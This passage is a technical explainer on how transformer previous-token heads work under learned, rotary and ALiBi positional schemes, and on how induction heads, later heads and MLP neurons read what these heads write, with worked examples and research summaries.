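| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 59% |
| 5 (current) | 5 | −3 | 2 | 8% |

The previous token gets the most attention, but some goes to its neighbours, much as it does in the real early heads. The example also has trouble with repeated tokens, as GPT-2's previous-token heads do. If position 4 contains the same token as position 5, it receives the penalty too, and position 3 gets the most attention.

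This method copes better with noise than aiming at one position. The position information lies on a smooth curve. If a head's query points at one position on the curve, the neighbouring positions score nearly as high, whereas if it points along the curve, the score changes steadily from one position to the next. For example, on a circle where neighbouring positions are 0.1 radians apart, aiming at one position separates it from its neighbours by 1 − cos(0.1), or 0.005, while pointing along the curve separates them by sin(0.1), or 0.1, which is 20 times as much. The larger gap is useful because the stream also contains a lot of unrelated content that leaks into these directions.

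*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 learns two kinds of position bias, one wave-like and one linear in distance. A linear bias towards later positions would be what these early heads need.

L4H11's scores before the softmax have a bright line at the previous token, rather than a dark line at the current one. The researcher thinks this head combines the signals that earlier previous-token heads have left in the stream. An experiment supports this view: averaging the stream's position information in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damaged L2H2, but doing the same just before layer 4 hardly affected L4H11.

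### A first-layer head that does match positions

A head in the first layer can't use any of this, because no earlier head has written anything. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines one such head, L0H3, in a two-layer attention-only model. To separate the effects of position and token on the head, the author ran the model with only the position vectors, with only the token embeddings, and with both.

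With position vectors alone, attention from position 8 went almost entirely to position 7. Positions 6 and 8 had the next-highest scores, roughly equal, and all other scores were much lower. With token embeddings alone, the start-of-text token received all the attention, and the average score was nearly the same at every other position because the texts were random. With both, attention went mainly to the start of the text and position 7, with about 7% each to positions 6 and 8.

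This head does match position vectors, which GPT-2's main previous-token heads seem not to do. But the combined score isn't the sum of the scores from the two partial runs, because it also includes the two mixed terms in the formula above. If the model normalizes its stream, removing the token embeddings would also magnify the position vectors, which may be why the peak looked so much sharper in that run.

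The method is not limited to an offset of one. Another first-layer head in the same model attends mainly to the token two positions back. Computed from position vectors alone, its attention is 59% on that token, 28% on the previous token and about 10% on the token three back.

The one exception for L0H3 was that, on position vectors alone, it failed to look back from position 1 to position 0. The model was probably trained with a start-of-text token always at position 0, so it may never have needed to treat that position normally.

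### Rotary embeddings turn the score into a sum of cosines

Most recent models, including Llama and Gemma, use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys instead of adding anything to the residual stream. The head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair f has its own frequency ω_f, which in the original design ranges from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000 radians per token.

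Suppose that in one of these planes the query has length a and angle α, and the key has length b and angle β. After rotation, the query at position i has angle α + iω and the key at position j has angle β + jω. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

a b cos(α + iω − β − jω) = a b cos(ωΔ + φ)

Here Δ = i − j is the offset and φ = α − β. The absolute positions have cancelled. The whole score is the sum of these terms:

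score(Δ) = Σ_f a_f b_f cos(ω_f Δ + φ_f)

To make a previous-token head, we want every cosine to reach its maximum at Δ = 1, so we set φ_f = −ω_f. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, use this construction to prove that a RoPE head can put as much of its attention as we like on the previous token, up to any fixed text length. All keys are the same vector, and every query is that vector rotated back by one step. They also prove that a head with no positional encoding can't do this, with a counterexample based on repeated tokens. If the score depends only on what is at each position, identical inputs must get identical attention. (A deeper head can partly escape this, since the causal mask lets earlier layers make its inputs different.)

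### A worked example with two frequencies

Take frequencies of 1 and 0.5, set both phases to peak at offset 1, and multiply by 5:

score(Δ) = 5 [cos(Δ − 1) + cos(0.5(Δ − 1))]

| Offset | First cosine | Second cosine | Score | Share among offsets 0–7 | Share among offsets 0–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 7.09 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 90.2% | 48.9% |
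| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 7.09 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.62 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.15 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 13 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 9.02 | | 18.3% |
| 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 9.42 | | 27.4% |

When the head can attend to eight tokens, it puts 90% of its attention on the previous one. The second frequency already matters at this length, because at offset 7 the first cosine has almost returned to its maximum and only the second cosine keeps the score low.

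The head fails on longer texts because the two cosines together repeat every 4π, or about 12.6 tokens. Offset 14 therefore scores almost as high as offset 1, and the previous token's share of the attention falls to 49%. Adding a third cosine with frequency 0.1, also set to peak at offset 1, restores the share to 88%. This slow cosine barely distinguishes the previous token from its neighbours, but it greatly lowers the score of offset 14.

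### Positional and symbolic heads

A RoPE head does not have to attend by position. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional on a given text if its scores depend only on where the earlier tokens are, so that shuffling those tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged. They call it symbolic if the scores depend only on what the tokens are, so that each score moves with its token. They prove that a head can be both only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score. They measure the two properties in real models by swapping blocks of text and checking whether the attention stays at the same positions or moves with the blocks.

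A previous-token head is positional in this sense, and so is any head that looks back a fixed number of tokens. A follow-up paper, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, May 2026), studied a version in which the text sets the offset. A 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer learned a task where a number such as 2 means "go back two tokens". The model needed positional heads to make the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer forward. A matching task with letters, in which the model looks for a particular symbol, needed only symbolic heads.

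The paper's construction for the number task extends the previous-token construction. All keys are the same vector, and the query for the number s is that vector rotated back by s steps, so the score is proportional to cos(ω(Δ − s)). Queries and keys in one layer of the trained model were arranged in much the same way.

The construction uses a single frequency, and Urrutia and colleagues showed that this can't work for long texts. Rotating repeatedly by ω gives n + 1 angles for offsets 0 to n. If we divide the circle into n equal arcs, two of these angles must share an arc, so some number of steps brings the rotation back to within 2π/n of where it started. With vectors of length one, the gap between the best score and the runner-up is therefore at most 2π²/n². For 100 tokens this is about 0.002, too small for softmax to separate the two scores unless they are made enormous. Real heads have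 dozens of frequencies, so their limit is much looser. Even so, the model trained on the number task barely worked on texts longer than those it was trained on, while the model trained on letters stayed above 90% accuracy at 53 times its training length.

### How closely real rotary heads follow the formula

The sum of cosines is exact, but the lengths a and b and the phase φ generally vary with the tokens. The sum depends only on the offset if all three are the same for every token. Cheng and colleagues checked this in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for heads that attend to a fixed offset below five. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. On average, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of their total squared length.

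In the first layer, the researchers could also explain why the queries and keys vary so little between tokens. In Gemma and Llama, all token embeddings share a common component, which the query and key matrices pick out. In Qwen, a bias added to every query or key is much larger than the differences between tokens. Where both queries and keys are this uniform, a table of attention scores would show almost the same value for every pair of tokens, so a researcher who read the QK circuit only in terms of tokens would miss what the head does.

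*TriAttention* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory needed for long texts, tested the formula on heads of every kind. It replaced each head's queries and keys with their averages and compared the scores the formula predicted with the real ones. In three models, the average correlation was above 0.5. For the first head in Qwen3-8B it was 0.72, so the offset explained roughly half of the variation in that head's scores.

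High frequencies matter most for looking back a short distance, since only they change much from one token to the next. When Cheng and colleagues stopped the rotation for a sample of high frequencies, attention to the preferred offset fell in all three models. Stopping medium frequencies had a smaller effect, and stopping low ones had the smallest. Barbero and colleagues found that most heads in Gemma 7B mainly use low frequencies, and that positional heads could be identified by their use of the highest ones. Two heads stood out in the first layer. One attended to the previous token and the other to the current token. Attending to the current token seems pointless, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that this head may be a training "bug".

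Some heads use both high and low frequencies. Another Gemma head attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start-of-text token. It seems to use the highest frequencies to check the position and a low one to fall back on the start-of-text token. On ordinary text this head would get a low previous-token score, although it relies on the same positional mechanism.

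Urrutia and colleagues (2025) partly disagree about the highest frequencies. They found that positional heads use moderately high frequencies, while heads that use the very highest spread their attention almost evenly. Their method may explain the difference, because it averages attention over blocks of text. A cosine that completes a cycle every six tokens would largely average out within a long block.

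### ALiBi subtracts a penalty for distance

A third scheme, ALiBi, leaves queries and keys alone and subtracts a penalty from the score:

score = (query · key) / √d_head − m Δ

The slope m is fixed in advance and differs between heads. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) gives the slope in the BLOOM models as 2^(−8(h+1)/H) for head h out of H, counting h from zero. With 16 heads, the slopes run from 0.71 down to 0.004.

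The penalty alone can't produce a previous-token head, because the current token always has the smallest penalty. If the query and key contribute nothing, the steepest head gives about 51% of its attention to the current token and 25% to the previous one. If it could also exclude the current token, for example through a matching penalty like the one in GPT-2's early heads, the previous token would get about 51%. Any sharper focus would have to come from the queries and keys, but they don't have to encode the direction "backwards", since the causal mask and the slope already supply it.

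### One behaviour, opposite signatures in the weights

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, compared previous-token heads in seven models across all three schemes. The comparison uses the eigenvalues of W_QK. A symmetric matrix, which scores "A attends to B" the same as "B attends to A", has only real eigenvalues. A matrix that rotates vectors has complex ones. Li's main measure is

D = (sum of the sizes of the imaginary parts) / (sum of the sizes of the eigenvalues)

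D is 0 for a symmetric matrix. The RoPE construction suggests that previous-token heads should have a higher D. For example, in a plane with frequency 1, if the key matrix leaves its input unchanged and the query matrix rotates its input back by one step, W_QK is a rotation by 1 radian and D is sin(1), or 0.84.

| Model | Positional scheme | Correlation of D with previous-token score, all heads | Median percentile of D, five strongest previous-token heads |
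|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | learned | 0.29 | 21st |
| OPT-1.3B | learned | 0.28 | 23rd |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 0.41 | 14th |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.25 | 26th |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 0.62 | 89th |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 0.60 | 85th |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 0.38 | 79th |

The last column completely separates the RoPE models from the others. The strongest previous-token heads are among the most rotational heads in the RoPE models and among the least rotational in the rest. The correlations over all heads don't show this split, because they are positive in every model and mostly reflect the many heads that hardly attend to the previous token. With seven models, a perfect split has a 1 in 35 chance of arising by luck, and only one of the models uses ALiBi.

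RoPE previous-token heads are rotational only in comparison with other trained heads. Their D is about 0.61, roughly the same as that of a head with random weights, so D alone can't distinguish them from untrained heads. They stand out because training lowers the D of the typical head in these models to between 0.40 and 0.45.

More specific measures support the link with RoPE. In the three RoPE models, heads with higher previous-token scores tended to have a larger share of their rotary part that treats "before" and "after" differently, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. In Llama, this part was also more concentrated at high frequencies in previous-token heads, with a correlation of 0.68. Li also calculated the first measure for the models with learned positions, as though they had rotary frequencies, and found no significant relationship with the previous-token score.

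Li then removed that part from one head at a time. The worked example shows why this should matter. Each of its terms splits in two:

cos(ω(Δ − 1)) = cos(ω) cos(ωΔ) + sin(ω) sin(ωΔ)

The first part is the same for offsets of 1 and −1, so only the second distinguishes backwards from forwards. If we delete the second part for both frequencies, the previous token's share of the attention across offsets 0 to 7 falls from 90% to 14%, and the current token's share becomes 85%. In the real models, Li measured the damage by how badly each model predicted repeated sequences, which depends on previous-token heads. The largest effect in each model came from one of its two strongest previous-token heads. In Pythia-410m, for example, the loss rose from 0.52 to 2.24. Between 92% and 99% of heads had almost no effect.

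For models with learned positions, Li suggests that the heads match neighbouring position vectors, a nearly symmetric operation. This explanation fits L0H3 in the two-layer model. It does not fit L4H11 in GPT-2, which kept working in the averaging test while ten positions shared a vector. L4H11 might instead look symmetric because it matches what earlier heads wrote, which also involves comparing contents.

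Even within one position-encoding scheme, a head can learn to attend to the previous token without the signature. Li trained two-layer models with a penalty that removed the "before and after" part of RoPE heads. These models took about 1.4 times as long to learn the task, but they still formed heads that attended most to the previous token. Forcing W_QK to be symmetric in models with learned positions slowed learning by a factor of 2.9 but didn't prevent it. In Pythia, the signature appeared at the same time as the behaviour, so it couldn't have been used to predict which head would specialize.

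A weight signature for one kind of head therefore has to be checked again under each positional scheme. Ranking heads by D puts good candidates for previous-token heads near the top in Pythia, but in GPT-2 small it puts L4H11, the model's clearest previous-token head, in the bottom quarter.

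## What later parts do with the previous token

A previous-token head's QK circuit determines where the head attends, but later layers receive only what its OV circuit writes. To trace the head's effect on those layers, we have to find what it writes and which heads and neurons read it.

### What the head writes

If a head gives all its attention to the previous position, it adds W_OV x to the stream, where x is the stream vector at the previous position. In the first layer, x is mostly the embedding e_t of the previous token t, so the head adds approximately W_OV e_t, the OV image of that token.

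This image should point in a different direction from the embedding. If W_OV left embeddings unchanged, the position of "York" in "New York" and the position of "New" in "York New" would both contain e_York + e_New, and later layers couldn't use that sum to determine which token came first. A head can avoid this by writing to directions that embeddings hardly use. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves other dimensions for the head to write to. But a head in GPT-2 small can write to only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so it can't pass on everything in the previous position's vector.

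Many other heads copy tokens directly into the predictions: attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues detect this by calculating the eigenvalues of the table W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so having mostly positive eigenvalues suggests that a head copies. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model were copying.

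The test can fail for individual tokens. In a two-token vocabulary, the table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues of 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average.

Some heads do the opposite of copying. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. In 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The paper's weight table replaces each raw embedding with the first MLP's output for that token, which is closer to the input to a layer 10 head. The same substitution makes sense for L4H11, GPT-2 small's clearest previous-token head, because it too comes after the first MLP.

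A previous-token head would rarely improve the model's predictions by copying directly, since this would make the model predict "New" again after "New York". The head's output is more useful to later heads and neurons.

### Three ways for a later head to use it

A later head reads the stream in three places, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways:

| Form of composition | What the earlier head changes | Matrix product |
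|---|---|---|
| Query | what the later head looks for | W_QKᵀ W_OV |
| Key | what it finds at each position | W_QK W_OV |
| Value | what it copies | W_OV′ W_OV |

W_OV belongs to the earlier head, and W_QK and W_OV′ belong to the later one. Replacing x_j in the attention score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j with the earlier head's output gives the key product, and replacing x_i instead gives the query product.

Value composition is the simplest form because the two heads act as one virtual head. Its OV matrix is W_OV′ W_OV, and its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns. Two previous-token heads in succession therefore copy from two positions back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they rarely saw a single head attend two positions back, although the small model with L0H3 has one. Query and key composition can't be reduced to a virtual head. They change where the later head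 attends, which allows more flexible computation.

### The induction circuit

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, use a previous-token head through key composition. Suppose the text is "Maria Lopez thanked Ana because Maria" and each word is one token. "Lopez" is a plausible next token.

| Position | Token | Previous token, written by the first head | Does it match "Maria"? |
|---|---|---|---|
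| 1 | Maria | none | no |
| 2 | Lopez | Maria | yes |
| 3 | thanked | Lopez | no |
| 4 | Ana | thanked | no |
| 5 | because | Ana | no |
| 6 | Maria (current) | because | no |

First, the previous-token head adds W_OV e_Maria to the stream at position 2 when the model processes "Lopez", before any repetition.

Second, the induction head, which is in a later layer, turns the current token "Maria" into a query. Its score for position 2 includes the term

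e_Mariaᵀ W_QK W_OV e_Maria

where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. If this number is large, the induction head attends to "Lopez". It doesn't attend to the first "Maria", because its keys describe the token before each position rather than the token at it.

Third, the induction head copies the token at position 2. Its own OV circuit raises the logit of "Lopez" by the corresponding entry of W_U W_OV′ W_E.

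We can check this account for the whole vocabulary with two tables. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E should give high scores when the two tokens are the same, and W_U W_OV′ W_E should raise the logit of the copied token. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of both tables, which were strongly positive for all the induction heads in their two-layer attention-only model. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition, but the signs were still new evidence because a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

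The induction heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which word usually follows which don't help on such text, but the heads still found the earlier copy of the current token and attended to the token after it. When there is no earlier copy, an induction head attends to the start-of-text token, where it has little to copy.

The induction head's attention pattern alone would be misleading here, because it shows attention from "Maria" to "Lopez" but does not show that the first "Maria" determined it. Elhage and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods could miss this too. Once the induction head puts nearly all its attention on "Lopez", a small change to the key barely affects that attention, so the first "Maria" appears unimportant.

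Real induction heads are often more complicated than the simple circuit. Some match more than one earlier token, using a first-layer head that looks further back. The simple circuit also has trouble if "Maria" was followed by "Lopez" in one place and "Garcia" in another. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) suggests that neurons could help in such cases by keeping the induction heads from activating, but this is speculation.

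### Measuring composition from the weights

To find pairs of heads that work together without examining every table, Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score. For key composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads strongly from the directions to which the earlier head writes strongly. They subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape.

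The original diagram of the two-layer model in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" showed only one first-layer head composing with the induction heads. A bug discovered later in the code had caused it to multiply the matrices in a different order, which doesn't affect the eigenvalues but changes the norm. In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

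Even when calculated correctly, the score depends heavily on how strongly each head uses each direction. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose ignoring these strengths and measuring only how far two heads' subspaces overlap. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the earlier head can write to, and let U′ do the same for the directions the later head's keys read. The projection kernel is

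PK = ‖Uᵀ U′‖² = Σ cos² θ_k

where the θ_k are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. PK is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and equals the head's dimension (64 in GPT-2 small) if they are identical. If all the matched directions are either identical or perpendicular, PK is simply the number of dimensions they share.

Here are three made-up pairs of heads with two dimensions each, where a, b and c are perpendicular directions:

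| Earlier head writes | Later head reads | Composition score | PK |
|---|---|---|---|
| a with strength 10, b with 1 | a with strength 10, c with 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| a with strength 10, b with 1 | a with strength 1, c with 10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| a and b with strength 1 | a and b with strength 1 | 0.71 | 2 |

The first two pairs share one direction each, but their composition scores differ by a factor of ten. The third pair overlaps completely and still has a lower composition score than the first. However, the strengths sometimes matter. If a head barely writes to a direction, a later head can't get much information from it, but PK still counts that direction fully.

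In a two-layer attention-only model, PK for keys was large for only two pairs of heads. Each pair joined one of the two strongest previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was high for only one of these pairs and gave more weight to unrelated pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested both measures on GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had labelled some of its heads by their roles in the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With some additions, 36 of the 144 heads had labels, including previous-token and induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and checked whether the labelled heads appeared near the top. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be roughly 0.25 for a random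 one.

| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

The composition score was hardly better than chance on average, and it did best for keys, the case that matters for induction. PK was clearly better for queries and keys but weak for values, where two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity scored above 0.4. PK's highest key scores included pairs linking L4H11 and another previous-token head, L5H6, to induction heads. On average, PK also scored higher than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

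This test checks only whether a measure picks out labelled heads, so a measure can score well even if it connects the wrong ones. PK also missed some known connections, and the labels come from a single task, so heads that matter only in other tasks count as errors. PK doesn't show what the overlap is for, either. For keys, it uses only the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's key matrix, so it can't show whether the later head looks for the same token or a different one. We still need the full table to determine that.

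The rankings did lead to the discovery that L4H7, which had high scores with many earlier and later heads, attends almost entirely to its own position. It is unclear what this achieves, because the residual stream already carries information forward at each position.

### Reading a neuron through a head

In most models, even a first-layer neuron can respond to the previous token. Pythia models are an exception because they run attention and the MLP in parallel. Their first MLP takes input only from the current token, as *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out.

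Suppose a first-layer gated neuron follows a perfect previous-token head. If c is the current token and p the previous one, and we ignore normalization, position and the other heads, then

gate reading = w_gateᵀ e_c + w_gateᵀ W_OV e_p

in reading = w_inᵀ e_c + w_inᵀ W_OV e_p

The first term on each line is the vocabulary projection from earlier. The second term scores each token in the vocabulary as the previous token. Elhage and colleagues derived the same product for ordinary neurons and compared it to a convolution, the operation in image networks that gives each nearby pixel its own set of weights. In a transformer, each attention head has its own set instead.

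The gate and in vectors therefore each need two token lists, one for the current token and one for the previous token. The two lists can be completely different, because W_OV moves the previous token's embedding to new directions. Someone who projected only w_in onto the vocabulary might find no pattern and conclude that the vector is unreadable.

### A constructed "New York" detector

The following neuron is made up to show the calculation. Its stream has three dimensions. The embedding of "New" is (1, 0, 0), that of "York" is (0, 1, 0), and no embedding uses the third dimension. The previous-token head copies the first coordinate of the previous token into the third, so W_OV e_New = (0, 0, 1). The neuron has

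w_gate = (0, 4, 0) and w_in = (0, 0, 3)

Projecting w_in straight onto the vocabulary gives zero for every token. Through the head, it gives 3 for "New":

w_inᵀ W_OV e_New = (0, 0, 3) · (0, 0, 1) = 3

The gate vector reads the current token and gives 4 for "York". To include a slightly negative gate, let the embedding of "Jersey" be (0, −0.25, 0), which gives a gate reading of −1. The embedding of "of" is zero in all three dimensions. With Swish (also called SiLU) as the gate function, the neuron's activations are:

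| Text | Gate reading | In reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 4 | 3 | SiLU(4) · 3 ≈ 11.8 |
| of York | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| New Jersey | −1 | 3 | SiLU(−1) · 3 ≈ −0.8 |
| of Jersey | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the out vector promotes "City", the neuron raises that token strongly after "New York", has no effect after "of York" and lowers it slightly after "New Jersey". In a real model, the zeros would be small nonzero numbers, because many other tokens would have components along these directions.

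A ReLU neuron could detect the pair too, but it would have to add the two readings and subtract a threshold, which the gated neuron doesn't need because it multiplies them. With a threshold of 5, the ReLU neuron would give 2 for "New York" and 0 for the other three.

The neuron's output also depends on which vector reads the previous token through the head. If the gate vector read "New" and the in vector read "York", "New York" would still give about 11.4, but "New Jersey" would give SiLU(3) · (−1), or about −2.9. A researcher who knew only that the neuron combined these two tokens would miss this difference.

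### Joining pieces of words in Llama 2

A similar handoff takes place when a language model reassembles a word that its tokenizer has split. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this in Llama 2-7B, whose MLP neurons are gated. They artificially split words that the tokenizer normally treats as one token, such as "poor" into "po" + "or". To judge how well the model reassembled a word, they measured how closely the stream at the last piece resembled the unsplit word's stream near the end of the model.

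To separate the two blocks, they compared pairs of words that shared one piece. For example, the model reconstructed "po" + "or" well (a cosine of 0.91) but "err" + "or" badly (0.48). The second piece is the same, so any difference must come from the first piece through attention. They then patched activations at the second piece from the successful word into the failed one. Replacing the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer) moved the result 53% of the way towards the successful word, more than replacing any other single component. In ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", a similar replacement moved the result only about 6% of the way.

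They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". This time, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and replacing the layer-1 MLP output closed 53%. This suggests that attention brings in the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second.

Three heads accounted for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap and heads 24 and 28 closed another 7%, but replacing all three together closed 39%. The effect came almost entirely from their value vectors at the first piece. Changing the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns made little difference, so these heads seem to attend to the first piece whatever it is. Their output is only weakly similar to the finished word's embedding, with an average cosine of 0.05, so a substantial part of the processing that forms the word is left to the MLP.

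Busigin and Pinter didn't study individual neurons, so we don't know whether the gate vectors read one piece and the in vectors the other, as in the constructed example. They found the same division of labour in twelve models. It took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary embeddings and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. This may be because a rotary head can locate the previous token immediately, while GPT-2's main previous-token heads depend on the output of earlier layers.

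### Predicting which neurons respond to context

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) used the same matrix product to find neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to a whole passage. Six of that layer's heads spread their attention over many earlier tokens, and Gibson approximated their combined effect on each neuron as a weighted sum over the text.

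The approximation begins with attention. Gibson split each head's attention score into a part for position and a part for the token, which required simplifying the normalization. The share of attention on position i is then approximately

p_i · a(t_i) / D

where p_i is the head's preference for that position, a(t_i) is its preference for the token there, and D is the sum of p_j · a(t_j) over all available positions. Compared with the real attention patterns, this typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

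D depends on the entire text, so it is the main obstacle to working from weights alone. But for a head that attends broadly, D is an average over many tokens and changes little between texts of a similar kind. Gibson therefore measured it once, on a single "calibration text" with an ordinary share of common words such as "the" and "of". The six heads also prefer similar positions, so one set of p_i can serve for all of them. Together they add to the input of a neuron with reading vector w approximately

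Σ_i p_i · c(t_i), where c(t) = Σ_h a_h(t) · (wᵀ W_OV,h e_t) / (s · D_h)

Here h runs over the six heads, e_t includes a fixed position vector, and s is the scale of the normalization before the MLP. The number c(t) is the score of token t read through the heads, weighted by the attention each head gives that token.

This shortcut wouldn't suit a previous-token head, because how much D varies depends on the sum of the squared p_i, which is 0.01 for a head that attends evenly to 100 tokens but close to 1 for one that attends to a single position. But if a head gives nearly all its attention to the previous token whatever the text, we already know its attention pattern and can use wᵀ W_OV e_t directly.

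To find context-sensitive neurons, Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of GPT-2's maximum text length. Gibson calculated c(t) for every token in the vocabulary and kept each neuron whose 20th-largest absolute value was above a threshold. Requiring 20 strong tokens excludes neurons that respond to only a few words. This method found hundreds of neurons, most of which corresponded to topics such as astronomy, programming or law.

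Neuron 704 distinguishes British and other Commonwealth English from American English. Its highest-scoring tokens include "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "BBC", and its lowest include "color", "favorite", "mom" and "Texas". It was not active on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it from its activations on that text.

Some of the selected neurons had only glitch tokens at the top of their lists. Gibson used a language model to label the neurons and told it to leave these out, along with offensive ones, so the published list looks tidier than the full set.

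Gibson then compared the predicted contributions with the real ones on 1,000 web texts, substituting "the" as the current token. For the typical neuron, the correlation was 0.95 and the prediction left 14% of the variance unexplained. With that correlation, shifting and rescaling the predictions could reduce the unexplained variance to about 10%, so part of the error is systematic. Gibson noticed such a bias in some neurons but couldn't explain it.

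Predictions were worse for texts with an unusual share of common words. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, the method consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible. Computer code also gave unusual values of D for two of the heads. A calibration text from the same domain should help, but then the researcher has to know what kind of text to expect.

The comparison covers only what six heads add to a neuron's input. It doesn't test whether the neuron affects the model's predictions. Each GPT-2 neuron has one reading vector, but a gated neuron has two, so we would have to do the calculation twice and multiply the results. Rotary embeddings would also complicate the calculation, because a head's preference between two tokens can change with their positions.

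### Fixed patterns, changing scales and many paths

All these products treat the attention pattern as fixed. In the "New York" example, the head gave all its attention to the previous token. In the language model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), even the strongest previous-token head gives that token only about 60% of its attention. At 60%, the in reading for "New York" would fall from 3 to 1.8 and the activation from 11.8 to 7.1, not counting anything the head copied from other positions.

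The attention pattern can also depend on the tokens themselves. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* calculated how strongly each first-layer head in GPT-2 attends from one token to another. In head 4, "Liber" has the highest score in the vocabulary when the current token is "tarian". Such a head begins to detect the pair before any neuron reads its output. A list based on w_inᵀ W_OV e_t would miss this because it describes only what happens once the head attends to a token.

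Normalization is a larger problem for gated neurons than for ordinary ones because it rescales both readings. If the stream at "York" were twice as long for unrelated reasons, the gate reading would fall from 4 to 2 and the in reading from 3 to 1.5. The activation would then fall by more than three quarters, from 11.8 to about 2.6. In the first attention block, we can calculate the scale exactly from each token and its position. From the first MLP onward, the scale also depends on the rest of the text, because attention has added to the stream.

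The number of paths also grows quickly with depth. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, information can pass through exactly one head in 144 ways, through two heads in different layers in 9,504 ways, and through three in 380,160. Allowing any number of heads gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion paths, not counting the MLPs or any query and key composition. Many of these paths probably contribute very little, and even a large matrix product may have no effect on predictions.

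For value composition, Elhage and colleagues measured the combined effect of all paths of a given length. They run the model once and record its attention patterns. They then run it again with those patterns fixed, saving each head's output without adding it to the stream, so every head receives only the original embeddings. In the next run they add the saved outputs to the stream, which lets information pass through one head before reaching another, and save the new outputs. Each further run allows paths through one more head, and the change in the model's loss measures the contribution of the longer paths. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads, called virtual heads, contributed little, so they could ignore them and concentrate on individual heads and the key composition behind induction.

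## Previous-token behaviour spread over several heads

An attention behaviour can be spread over several heads, although researchers usually attribute it to one, as the terms "previous-token head" and "induction head" suggest. A model's designers choose the number of heads before training, and nothing in training limits a head to one job or prevents several heads from sharing a job. In GPT-2 small, nearly half of the heads attend more to the previous position, on average, than to any other, so L4H11 may be only the clearest part of a previous-token behaviour spread over several heads.

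A model could gain from sharing the work. If two heads have the same attention pattern, together they add to position i

Σ_j A_ij (W_OV + W_OV′) x_j

which is exactly what one wider head would add. A head can read only as many dimensions of the stream as it has dimensions of its own, so two heads that attend to the previous token can copy up to twice as much about it.

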